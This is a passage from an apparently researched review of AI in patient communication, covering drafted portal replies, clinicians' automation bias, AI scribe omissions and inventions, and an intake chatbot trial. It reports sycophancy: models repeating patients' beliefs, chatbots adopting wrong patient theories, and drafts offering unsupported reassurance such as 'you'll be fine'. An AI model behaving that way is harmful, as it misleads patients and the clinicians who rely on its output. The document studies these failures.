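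This affects how much weight a doctor should give a draft. In the earlier example, a draft that named lisinopril as the cause of the cough raised her estimate from 30% to 56%. Now suppose the software repeats whatever patients are sure of, and the man wrote that he was sure the tablets were the cause. The draft would name lisinopril just as often when the cause was a cold. It would only repeat the patient's opinion, which she had already read, so her estimate should stay at 30%.

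Telling a model not to flatter may not be enough to stop it. On general tests of sycophancy, Shi and colleagues tried eight instructions, including one that explicitly warned against it. Even with the most effective instruction, GPT-4o-mini gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 77%. Training on examples that paired these questions with firm replies raised the share of answers that resisted, but that share stayed below 10% in all three models.

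### What warmth can do for patients

A cold reply has drawbacks too. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* reports that empathy from clinicians can reduce patients' pain and anxiety and make them more satisfied with their care, and that a lack of it can do harm. It is much less certain that the same words have these effects when they come from software. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 77 of the 415 negative comments were complaints that an answer was cold, about twice the number of complaints about too much empathy. Some caregivers said kind wording made them feel the chatbot had considered their emotions.

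A patient who feels heard may also say more. Therapists rely on this, and it could matter for chatbots, since many users in the Oxford trial of medical scenarios left important details out of their first message. Suppose a chatbot gets a case right 85% of the time if the patient mentions the key symptom and 40% of the time if he doesn't, and that a warm tone lowers both figures by 7 points. The warm chatbot would still get more cases right overall if its tone led at least 16 more patients in every 100 to mention the symptom. Whether warmth has anything like this effect is an open question. Warmth probably helps less when AI drafts a reply to a patient's message, because the patient has already written it, although a kind reply may make him readier to write again or to admit that he stopped taking his tablets.

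Warmth could also help people follow good advice, but Kim's experiment suggests that this depends on whether they find the warmth sincere. The safest form of warmth may be practical help, which raised trust in Seitz's experiments without seeming fake. For the man with the cough, this could mean telling him how to sleep more comfortably until he hears from the doctor.

### Sympathy without feeling

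Simulated empathy also raises an ethical objection that would stand even if every medical fact were right. Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and bioethicist, and the philosopher Carlos Montemayor argue that AI cannot provide the empathy that medicine needs. On their view, an empathetic doctor is moved by a patient's situation, and this emotional response helps the doctor notice what matters to the patient. Software that writes "I understand how frightening this is" has no such response, so its words imitate care that nobody is giving.

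Defenders of empathic AI, including the psychologists Michael Inzlicht and Paul Bloom, focus more on how the words affect the person who receives them. If a lonely or frightened person feels better understood, that is a real benefit, and software can offer it at any hour without getting tired. Doctors also say kind things on days when they feel very little, and few patients would call this deception.

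*Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* reports that the philosopher Karola Kreitmair separates expressing empathy from recognising another person and accepting the responsibilities of a clinical relationship. Both sides can therefore be partly right, because software can produce a comforting sentence but can't take on an obligation to call the patient the next day. The article suggests that a system may acknowledge distress as long as it doesn't present itself as a clinician with feelings.

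Whether simulated empathy deceives depends on what the reader comes to believe. Many people know that a chatbot feels nothing, and Seitz's participants seem to have found its claims of emotion fake rather than convincing. For them the problem is insincerity more than deception. The risk of deception is greater for someone who is very lonely or unwell and comes to think that the chatbot cares about them.

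A warm tone can also mislead when an AI drafts a doctor's message, because the patient reads the draft as the doctor's own words. "I'm sorry to hear about your cough" is close to a convention, like "Yours sincerely", and the doctor can honestly send it after reading the patient's message. But "I've been thinking about you since your last visit" is a claim about the doctor, and if it's false she should delete it, even if the patient would like to read it.

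### Two replies to a frightened man

Suppose the man writes again. He is still coughing, his father died of lung cancer, and he is terrified that he has it too. The doctor sees two drafts. Both say that she is sorry he is so frightened, that lisinopril often causes a dry cough and a cold can cause one too, and that she will change his tablets. Both also say that he needs a chest X-ray if he is still coughing in four weeks, and that he should call the same day if he coughs up blood or has trouble breathing.

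One draft ends, "Cancer is an unlikely cause of such a recent cough, but please don't skip the X-ray if it lasts." The other ends, "Please put cancer out of your mind. It's only the tablets, and you'll be fine."

The drafts contain the same facts and the same sympathy, but the second ending claims more than the facts support. It rules out cancer, which nobody can do from a message, and it leaves out the cold. If one in 200 patients like him has cancer, the second ending would be right about cancer 199 times out of 200. A doctor who sent it often might therefore never learn that it was unsafe, and a test that only marked answers right or wrong would hardly penalise it. Among 10,000 such patients, 50 would have cancer, and if the reassurance led a fifth of those 50 to skip the X-ray, ten people would find out later than they should.

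Removing the sympathy would not fix this. "Diagnosis: drug-related cough. Cancer excluded." has no sympathy in it and makes the same mistake. The doctor can keep "I'm sorry you're so frightened", but she should treat "you'll be fine" as a prognosis and check it like any other medical claim. Before introducing a drafting tool, a hospital could test it for the same fault by giving it each case twice with the same chart, once with a calm message from the patient and once with a frightened one. If the draft to the frightened patient makes the illness sound less likely, the tool is changing its medical claims in response to the patient's fear.

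## Whether clinicians catch the errors in AI drafts

A doctor can delete "you'll be fine" from a draft only if she notices that it promises too much. Hospitals that require clinician review rely on her to notice such errors. The view that AI is only a tool also depends on this, because her signature adds no authority to a sentence she has read but not judged. How often she notices depends partly on the kinds of mistakes in the drafts and partly on how people read text that already looks finished.

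### What drafts get wrong

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared LLM drafts with clinicians' own replies at Dartmouth Health, a large rural health system in the United States. They gathered 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care clinicians, used 144,000 of them to adapt models to the task, and drew their test messages from the rest. With the help of 13 doctors and nurses, they divided the content of clinicians' replies into eight themes, such as empathy, questions about symptoms, and advice on what to do if things get worse. A classifier then labelled the themes in the drafts and in the clinicians' replies. Four of the themes cover diagnosis, treatment and questions to the patient:

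| Share of replies containing | Clinicians | Models with a basic prompt | Models told about the themes | Models trained on the themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 94% | 28% |
| A plan for tests or treatment | 19% | 82% | 79% | 31% |
| A question about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 26% | 29% |
| A question about medication | 30% | 5% | 13% | 20% |

With a basic prompt, the models assessed the patient's condition more than twice as often as clinicians did and proposed a plan more than four times as often, but they hardly ever asked a question. Seegmiller and colleagues warn that this could lead to overdiagnosis and overtreatment.

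Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote that she constantly felt sick. The AI's reply suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet. A physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. The AI's advice may have been true of the drug, but the draft offered it before anyone knew enough to answer her. A draft that told the man with the cough to switch tablets without asking whether he had caught a cold would have the same fault.

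The gap between clinicians and models in how often they ask questions is probably smaller than the table shows. For two of the three test sets, the researchers paid clinicians to write replies guided by the list of themes, and these clinicians may have asked more questions than a doctor with a full inbox would. When one set of models was trained only on the 144,000 real conversations, just 2% of their drafts included a question about symptoms, which suggests that everyday replies also contain few questions. The model percentages are averages across three models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, and larger models may do better.

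The researchers also estimated how much a clinician would have to edit. A second model compared each draft, sentence by sentence, with the reply a clinician had written. Drafts from the best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt that described the themes, covered 43% of what clinicians wrote, but only 20% of the draft text matched the clinicians' replies. At those rates, a clinician who wants to send ten sentences would get a draft of about 21, keep four, delete the other 17, and write six herself.

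Seegmiller and colleagues describe this as a reduction in editing of about 26%. But their measure uses deleting the whole draft and then writing the reply as the baseline. If she starts from the draft instead of a blank page, she writes four fewer sentences but has to read 21 to find the four she can keep. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the study, guesses that drafts will not help substantially until physicians edit less than 30% of the content.

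A draft can need heavy editing without being wrong. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the estimated reduction in editing was only 24%, so the best models matched a given clinician about as well as a colleague would. Some clinicians always tell patients what to do if their symptoms get worse, for example, while others think this burdens patients more than it helps them. Because sound replies vary so much, a reviewer can't treat a draft's unfamiliarity as a sign of error.

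In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a physician read 100 real drafts from Stanford's portal alongside the available chart information and found at least one error in 57 of them. The true rate is probably lower, because the researchers chose half the drafts from those an automated checker had flagged. The physician found faulty clinical reasoning in 54 of the 57, but this is a broad category that appears to include advice that doesn't fit the clinic's procedures.

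Dangerous errors are rarer. In 2024, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, had GPT-4 answer 100 invented patient questions. TechTarget's *Gen AI patient portal messages OK, but need human review* reports that radiation oncologists thought 58% of the replies needed no editing, but 7.1% would have put the patient at risk if sent unedited, and 0.6% could have led to a death. Most of the dangerous replies failed to tell the patient to seek care urgently. Newer models have replaced GPT-4, so these rates are mainly of historical interest, but advice of this kind was missing again when researchers tested the reviewers.

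### Planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington a simulated inbox. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the procedure. Each physician read 18 patient messages with AI drafts, edited the drafts as they saw fit, and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

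- One misspelled the name of a medication.
- One gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

On average, the 20 physicians missed the errors in 66.6% of the flawed drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. At least 13 missed each error, and only five flagged the problem in the draft about the child. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each flawed draft unedited.

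At most nine physicians sent any given flawed draft unchanged, but at least 13 missed its error. So for every flawed draft, at least four physicians changed something and left the error in. They may have added a greeting or shortened a paragraph. Guo and colleagues report that clinicians in live pilots nearly always needed to edit drafts before sending them, but those edits don't show that the clinicians checked the medical content, because a clinician can improve a draft's wording without considering whether the child has diabetes.

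After the task, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 80% that they reduced mental workload and 70% that they were accurate. Fifteen of the 20 thought the drafts were safe to use, but 19 of the 20 had sent at least one error, so at least 14 of those 15 had just sent one. Since physicians can't report errors they didn't notice, hospitals that judge a drafting tool's safety by asking clinicians will miss those errors too.

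The experiment was small, and its simulated inbox differed from a real one in ways that could have made physicians more or less likely to catch errors. More than one draft in five contained a serious error, and clinicians may be less alert if harmful errors are much rarer in practice. But a doctor who knows the child and his parents might remember something that makes her doubt the draft, and she has more reason to take care when a real patient could be harmed. All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many of them would have suspected a stomach bug without one.

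### Training and warning signals

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians trained to use LLMs are still misled by errors in their output. Their paper, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in how LLMs work, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

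Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the group with unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group with errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (with a margin of error from about 8 to 20 points). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% of cases with errors.

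The effect on the flawed cases was probably larger than these averages suggest, because both groups received the same advice on the other three cases. If the groups scored equally on those, the loss on the three flawed cases would have averaged about 28 points. Looking at the advice was also optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial showed that physicians could still be misled after 20 hours of instruction. It did not show that the training was useless, because untrained physicians might have done worse, and the trial had no untrained group for comparison, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

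A follow-up trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a more specific kind of help, which was to show physicians signals of the AI's accuracy. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians saw only the advice. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three LLMs of different families and shown with a coloured traffic light. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the margin of error puts the gain anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

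The trial can't separate the effect of the general benchmark score from that of the traffic light. The light was probably more useful, because a physician can use a red light to decide which recommendation to check, whereas she can infer from a benchmark score only that some recommendations will be wrong. But the light is also advice from AI. If all four models worked from a prompt that left out the nurse's note about the man's cold, the three raters could easily give a green light to a draft that named his tablets as the cause.

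Both trials tested diagnosis, not messaging. The physicians had to work through a case and defend a conclusion, which gave them a reason to think independently. A doctor answering portal messages can send a draft without writing down any reasoning, so she might notice fewer errors. However, many portal messages are about refills and appointments, where errors are easier to see and do less harm. The trials are good evidence that wrong advice can mislead trained physicians, but they don't show how often doctors miss errors in drafted messages.

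### Why the errors get through

A doctor who reads a parent's message about a vomiting child without a draft reply has to ask herself what could be wrong. If she reads it next to a draft about stomach viruses, she can easily ask only whether the draft sounds right. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of a first answer to influence later judgement. Biro and colleagues mention two related habits: reading the draft as confirmation of what one already thinks, and failing to see other diagnoses once a plausible one is on the screen.

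Wrong AI suggestions can strongly sway even experienced radiologists. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions, getting the first ten right to build trust and then 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Because the researchers planted the errors, these figures don't predict how often radiologists go wrong at work, but they show that experience reduces the effect without removing it.

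The use of AI may not be the main reason clinicians miss errors. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered to a similar extent. A draft by a nurse or a junior doctor could presumably anchor a reviewer too, though a colleague might say when she was unsure.

Clinicians don't always anchor on AI output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's assessment before a consultation with notes by physicians who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The physicians who had the assessment don't seem to have copied it. But they could also learn about the patient during the consultation,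 whereas a doctor answering a portal message may have only the message, the chart and the draft.

The second cause is that most drafts are fine. A clinician who has approved 30 sound drafts in a row has less reason to expect a fault in the next one, and Biro and colleagues suspect that the physicians in their study became less vigilant for this reason. Better software would make the problem worse, because clinicians who rarely have to correct the wording get less practice at questioning a draft that reads well. The Mayo Clinic's raters thought its in-house drafts needed far less editing than Epic's, but Cao and colleagues did not establish that either kind was clinically safe.

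Even so, more accurate drafts can be safer overall. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 drafts contain a harmful error and reviewers miss two thirds of them, so about 33 reach patients. If an improved model halves the errors to 25, but reviewers relax and miss 90% of them, about 23 reach patients, although reviewers now catch only two or three errors for every 1,000 drafts they read.

Omissions are hard to catch for a different reason. A doctor can check a wrong dose against the chart, but if a draft fails to tell a patient with a swollen, painful calf to get help today, every sentence in it may be true. The doctor will notice the gap only if she already has in mind what the reply should contain. Sánchez reports a small experiment in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark,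 the readers' median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. They seem to have taken the lack of a mark as a sign that nothing was there.

However, omissions can't explain all the failures in the simulated inbox. At least 13 of the 20 physicians also missed a misspelled drug name, which was visible in the draft. The experiment had only four errors and 20 physicians, so it can't establish whether people overlook missing advice more often than wrong words.

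Time pressure is the last likely cause, and the easiest to overestimate. Patients now send far more messages than they did in 2020. AONL's *Patient portal messages climb, altering care delivery* mentions an editorial that urges health systems to schedule time for clinicians to answer messages, since they will otherwise do so after hours or leave patients without a reply. Biro and colleagues suggest that physicians may be so overworked that they welcome any technology that might ease their workload, despite its risks. But none of these experiments varied the time available. The physicians in the first Qazi trial had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, about five times as long as doctors in Groningen typically spent on a reply, and flawed advice still misled them. More time would probably help, but only if doctors used it to think about the patient before reading the draft or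 to look for evidence against the draft.

### What review costs

At Columbia University's medical centre, overall response times rose by 8.6% after the tool was introduced, even though replies that used a draft went out sooner. TechTarget attributes part of the rise to the duty to review and perhaps correct each draft, which the researchers recognised as an added mental burden. This burden may also have discouraged clinicians from using drafts at all.

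The tool did not meaningfully reduce the time clinicians spent on messages after hours. For messages that arrived outside clinic hours, it was associated with more after-hours work. This may be because drafts make replying feel easy, so a doctor who used to stop at six answers a few more messages from home. The researchers urged caution about the after-hours findings because the data were not robust.

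Results elsewhere were slightly better. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, the study of a large New York health system, found that drafts cut turnaround time by 6.76%, although clinicians took marginally more steps in the inbox. Turnaround measures how long the patient waits, so it can fall because a doctor opens a message earlier, even if she spends just as much time on it.

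Neither study measured how carefully clinicians checked the drafts. The quickest way to save time with a drafting tool is to check less, so a hospital can't tell from faster replies whether clinicians are typing less or thinking less about the patient.

Careful checking could still be worth the time. Suppose a hospital gives clinicians one more minute per draft, and they use it to open the chart and look for what the draft leaves out. This adds just under 17 hours per 1,000 drafts. If the share of harmful errors they miss falls from two thirds to one third, they stop about 17 more errors, or roughly one for each extra hour. Few hospitals would consider that too much time if one of those errors involved a child's ketoacidosis. But the extra minute would use up much of the time that drafting is supposed to save, and no trial has shown that it would have this effect. Hospitals could also limit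 how many drafts a clinician reviews or have software check them first.

### How many errors reach patients

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 drafts that clinicians review and use, 50 contain a harmful error. If the clinicians miss two thirds of these errors, as the physicians in the simulated inbox did, they would catch about 17 and send about 33. Review would raise the share of messages without a harmful error from 95% to 96.7%.

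The two thirds comes from a small experiment, and the 50 is an assumption. For comparison, *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) had physicians evaluate four public chatbots on 222 questions. They judged 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, and 13% of GPT-4o's and Llama's. These models are no longer new, and public chatbots do not have the patient's chart, so drafting tools may well do better. The number of harmful messages per 1,000 changes a great deal with both assumptions:

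| Drafts with a harmful error | Reviewers miss one third | Reviewers miss two thirds | Reviewers miss nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 1,000 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 50 in 1,000 | 17 | 33 | 45 |
| 130 in 1,000 | 43 | 87 | 117 |

Not every harmful error that reaches a patient will injure someone. The mother of the child with ketoacidosis might take him to hospital regardless of the message. The number of harmful errors that reach patients also depends on how many drafts clinicians use. If they used only a fifth of the 1,000 drafts, as at NYU Langone, and were as likely to pick a flawed draft as a sound one, about seven harmful errors would get through instead of 33. They probably discard flawed drafts more often than sound ones, at least when the flaw is obvious.

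Clinicians can also introduce errors. A doctor who edits a correct draft might delete a warning that the patient needed, and the planted-error experiment was not designed to count such mistakes. This matters for the view that AI can be an authority within tested limits, because if reviewers catch few errors and introduce others, reviewed messages could be no safer than the software's unreviewed drafts. It is a separate question whether a reviewer should be held responsible for an error that most of her colleagues would also have missed.

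Errors in AI drafts are best compared with errors in replies that clinicians write unaided. Doctors without AI also overlook blood clots and misspell drug names. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors affect about 5% of adult outpatients in the United States, but this covers whole episodes of care, not messages. A draft might also prevent some mistakes, for example by including a warning about swollen lips that a tired doctor might forget to give a patient on lisinopril.

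Direct comparisons of AI's replies with clinicians' do not show how often clinicians' unaided replies contain harmful errors, and that rate remains unknown. *AI on par with humans in drafting MyChart messages, study finds*, an article in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a 2024 study at NYU Langone in which 16 primary care physicians rated 344 pairs of replies without knowing which were AI's. The scores for accuracy, completeness and tone did not differ significantly. A much smaller study in the review by Hu and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy. But average ratings can hide rare dangerous replies. If one reply in 20 is dangerous, the other 19 largely determine the average, and the raters may miss the dangerous one just as clinicians reviewing AI drafts do.

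Researchers could compare replies written with and without AI drafts by giving the same simulated messages to two groups of physicians, only one of which receives drafts. Other physicians would grade the replies without knowing which group wrote them. The messages would need to include cases like the child with ketoacidosis about as often as they appear in a real inbox. If reviewed drafts resulted in harmful replies to 33 patients in 1,000, and physicians working unaided sent harmful replies to 10, using drafts would mean 23 more patients received harmful replies. If unaided physicians sent harmful replies to 50, using drafts would mean 17 fewer did, even if reviewers missed two thirds of the errors in the drafts.

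## How AI summaries shape what clinicians learn from patients

AI also summarises what patients tell clinicians. A doctor reviewing an AI-drafted reply can compare it with the patient's own message. But when an AI scribe writes up a consultation, or an intake chatbot summarises a patient's answers, later readers often have only the summary.

### From conversation to note

An AI scribe transcribes speech, then writes a note from the transcript. The review *For the record* points out that transcription only has to be faithful to what people said, while writing the note takes judgement about what is relevant, how to organise it and what to leave out. According to *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* (Ursin and Salloch, 2026), vendors often advertise that their scribes keep only the "useful" information. The scribe sorts this information under four standard headings: what the patient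 reports, what the clinician finds, the clinician's assessment and the plan.

*Beyond human ears* points out that AI scribes work from sound alone, so they miss body language and visible distress. A reader of the finished note cannot tell whether the scribe left something out or never recorded it.

An intake chatbot has more influence than a scribe because it also chooses the questions. A doctor has heard whatever her scribe leaves out, but if a chatbot never asks about missed tablets, nobody may find out about them. A chatbot can also follow the patient's theory too closely. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) had an LLM play patients who insisted on a wrong explanation for their symptoms. All six chatbots tested became less accurate, with GPT-4o falling from 82% to 74% and GPT-3.5 from 64% to 25%. These models are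 old, and few real patients insist so firmly on a wrong explanation. But if such a chatbot also writes the summary, it could present the patient's guess to the doctor as a finding.

### A remark that disappears

Suppose the man with the cough sees his doctor, who uses an AI scribe. She asks whether he is taking his lisinopril. "Mostly," he says. "I left them off for a few days, up to yesterday. The cough was maybe a bit better, I don't know." His blood pressure is high. The note reads: "Persistent dry cough. On lisinopril for hypertension. Blood pressure 158/94."

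Every statement in the note is true, but the scribe has left out the break in treatment and reworded "mostly" as "on lisinopril". It has also listed the cough and the blood pressure as separate facts, although the break could connect them. A colleague who reads the note next week may conclude that the dose is too low and raise it. If she had the patient's remark, she would see that his blood pressure may be high because he had stopped the tablets, and she would have a weak clue that the drug is causing his cough.

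As with a warning missing from a draft reply, there is no sentence for his doctor to question, so she will notice the omission only if she remembers the remark unprompted. Her colleague wasn't in the room and can't notice it.

Software that checks notes has the same difficulty. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made 500 pairs of notes that differed by one planted error and had LLMs compare each note with the transcript. Across eight setups, the LLMs scored the flawed note below the correct one in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50–63% when it was a missing fact (ties count as half, and chance is 50%).

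Software was better at checking notes for omissions when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. But even the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it also wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones.

People may be less prone to this weakness. Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians in the simulated inbox caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they missed most of both. But those physicians had the patient's message in front of them, and the omitted content was advice. A clinician reading a scribe's note usually has no such original to compare it with.

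### Agent or filter?

Ursin and Salloch argue that AI scribes are "epistemic agents" rather than transcription tools, meaning that they help produce clinical knowledge and control how beliefs form. A scribe selects which parts of a conversation enter the record, and later decisions depend on that record.

This describes the AI scribe's influence well, but "agent" is a doubtful name for the scribe. A paper form with no space for missed tablets also shapes what a doctor learns, but people don't call the form an agent. Ursin and Salloch class a human scribe as a "recorder under supervision", although a human scribe also selects and rearranges what people say. Human and AI scribes would both be agents if the test were selecting information, and both be recorders if it were working under supervision.

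Ursin and Salloch concede that scribes lack intentionality, so they are not agents in the full philosophical sense, and that their agency depends on human design choices and on how clinics use them. "Filter" would be a better word, provided it is clear that the scribe also rewrites the information. It directs attention to the vendor that chose what to keep and the hospital that bought the product, whereas "agent" suggests that the scribe itself could be held responsible for what it left out.

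Ursin and Salloch's main worry is that writing a note can be part of thinking about a case, and doctors may lose some of that thinking when AI writes it for them. As a doctor types "taking lisinopril", she might remember that her patient said he "mostly" takes it, and ask him about it. If she only edits a finished note, she may miss that moment of doubt. But a doctor who isn't typing can look at the patient and listen, and may hear the hesitation in the first place. Ursin and Salloch suggest that AI scribes should ask physicians to confirm or refine key conclusions instead of filling them in automatically.

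### How often scribes omit and invent

In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, tried an AI scribe in their clinics. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that the physicians assessed 356 of the notes, usually on the day of the visit. The physicians found omissions in 18% of the notes and invented content in 11.5%. In 5.3%, they found an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. One note left out a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. Another confused a drug that the patient had stopped years earlier with one stopped the day before.

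There were more omissions than inventions, but fewer were serious: the physicians rated seven of the 64 omissions as potentially serious, compared with nine of the 41 inventions. However, an omission counted only if the physician thought she would have included the information herself, so the count excludes any patient remarks she had forgotten.

The physicians' light editing suggests that many omissions could survive. Among 960 notes with editing data, the physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes untouched, which kept the scribe's selection in those notes as it was.

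A newer audit, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), tested three commercial scribes in June and August 2026 on 142 recorded or scripted consultations, which produced 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and other AI calls tried to refute each one. After this check, 31.3% of the notes still had at least one error. The figure was 24.8% excluding invented names, sexes and dates, which a link to the patient's record might have prevented. The largest group of errors involved allergies and medications. One scribe replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned, and two scribes recorded physical examinations in telephone consultations.

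About 15% of the notes had a verified omission, close to the 18% at Davis. But omissions made up only 23% of the errors in this audit, compared with 54–86% in earlier ones. Such figures depend heavily on the standard used. When Fox and colleagues told the same model to be lenient instead of strict, it accepted 79% of suspected errors instead of 9%. Two clinicians reviewed 13 serious-looking errors that the strict process had rejected and judged all of them genuine. The 31.3% may therefore be too low, unless clinicians tend to agree with whatever an auditor shows them. The lead author works for Composo, which runs its own AI evaluation software, but the audit tested none of the company's products.

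Fox and colleagues cite a vendor-affiliated study with much lower figures, in which 50 doctors found an omission rate of 3.45% and an invention rate of 1.47%. The omission rate is a share of the sentences in the transcript, while the invention rate is a share of the sentences in the note. If a scribe condensed 100 spoken sentences into 30, these rates would mean about 3.5 omissions and 0.4 inventions, a larger difference than the percentages suggest.

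Hospitals will not learn these rates from complaints alone. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) covers 50,123 encounters in which 470 physicians used a scribe. Only 55 of those physicians gave written feedback, and they gave it on just 0.93% of all the encounters.

Clinicians' own notes are far from complete. Fox and colleagues used AI to compare 98 clinician-written notes with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Missing facts were the most common kind of discrepancy in the larger set. This standard is harsh, because a good note leaves things out on purpose. They also cite a comparison of 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers on five standard cases, in which the AI notes scored lower in every respect. AI scribes probably still omit more than a careful clinician, but perhaps no more than a rushed one.

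### An intake chatbot in two Chinese hospitals

The best evidence on intake chatbots comes from a randomised trial of PreA, which is built on a small GPT-4-series model. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports results for 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two busy hospitals in western China in early 2025. Patients used PreA alone, used it with a helper, or went straight to the specialist. PreA interviewed those who used it for about three and a half minutes, then wrote a report with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading the report before meeting the patient.

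| | PreA alone | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Ease of communication, rated by patients (out of 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Physician's attentiveness, rated by patients (out of 5) | 3.87 | 3.36 |
| Value of the report, rated by physicians (out of 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |

Having a helper made no significant difference. Consultations were 29% shorter with PreA, yet patients felt their doctors listened better. Perhaps the doctors already knew the basic history and used the time to discuss the problem. But patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have influenced their ratings. The doctors' ratings are even more biased in PreA's favor, because the report for the other patients gave only their age and sex.

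The trial did not test whether the specialists reached the right diagnosis or whether patients recovered sooner. Consultations may have been shorter because PreA had already collected the important information, or because doctors stopped asking questions once they had a tidy history. If the man with the cough had not told the chatbot about his missed tablets, a doctor with three minutes might not have asked about them.

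A classifier could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had seen the chatbot's report from notes by those who had not. The paper calls this "compelling evidence" that the physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

The result makes wholesale copying unlikely in this trial, but the researchers had shown the report on the patient's phone so that physicians could not paste it into their notes. In a hospital where the summary appears inside the record, physicians could copy it with one click.

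Influence on the physicians' thinking is harder to rule out. Of the 72 physicians who found PreA useful for decisions, 63 valued its diagnostic suggestions. When the physicians had filled in the relevant part of the note, it agreed with PreA's report more than 90% of the time. They may have reached the same conclusions independently, and agreement was easy because the report could list up to three diagnoses. Still, the classifier could miss a real effect. If PreA led some physicians to blame a drug and others to blame an infection, the two groups of notes could look much the same overall even if all of those physicians were wrong.

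The classifier also could not detect what PreA had filtered out. If a patient mentioned a symptom to the chatbot but it never reached the doctor, it would be missing from the doctor's note, and nothing in the note would show the omission. To measure such omissions, researchers would have to compare the chatbot's transcripts with its reports, then ask patients what they had wanted the doctor to know.

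Training also affects what a chatbot filters out. Before the trial, the researchers trained a second version of PreA on 515 recorded primary care consultations. In tests with simulated patients, this version repeated the doctors' shortcuts, left out parts of the history that guidelines recommend, and gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases.

### When the patient cannot correct the record

The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs done to people as sources of knowledge. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a listener to give someone less credibility than they deserve, as when a doctor discounts a woman's pain because he thinks women exaggerate. In hermeneutical injustice, people can't make an experience understood because society lacks the concepts for it. Fricker's example is a woman who had postnatal depression before medicine recognised the condition.

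A scribe that drops the man's remark has no prejudice against him, so the omission is not testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense. The case for calling it an injustice is stronger if errors mainly affect certain groups. Ursin and Salloch note that speech recognition is often less accurate for people with strong accents, non-standard dialects or speech impairments, whose accounts may be simplified in the record or missing from it. The clearest injustice could come at the man's next visit, if he says, "I told you I'd stopped taking them," and the new doctor believes the note instead of him. She would be treating an AI summary as better evidence of what he said than his own memory, even though she wasn't at the earlier visit.

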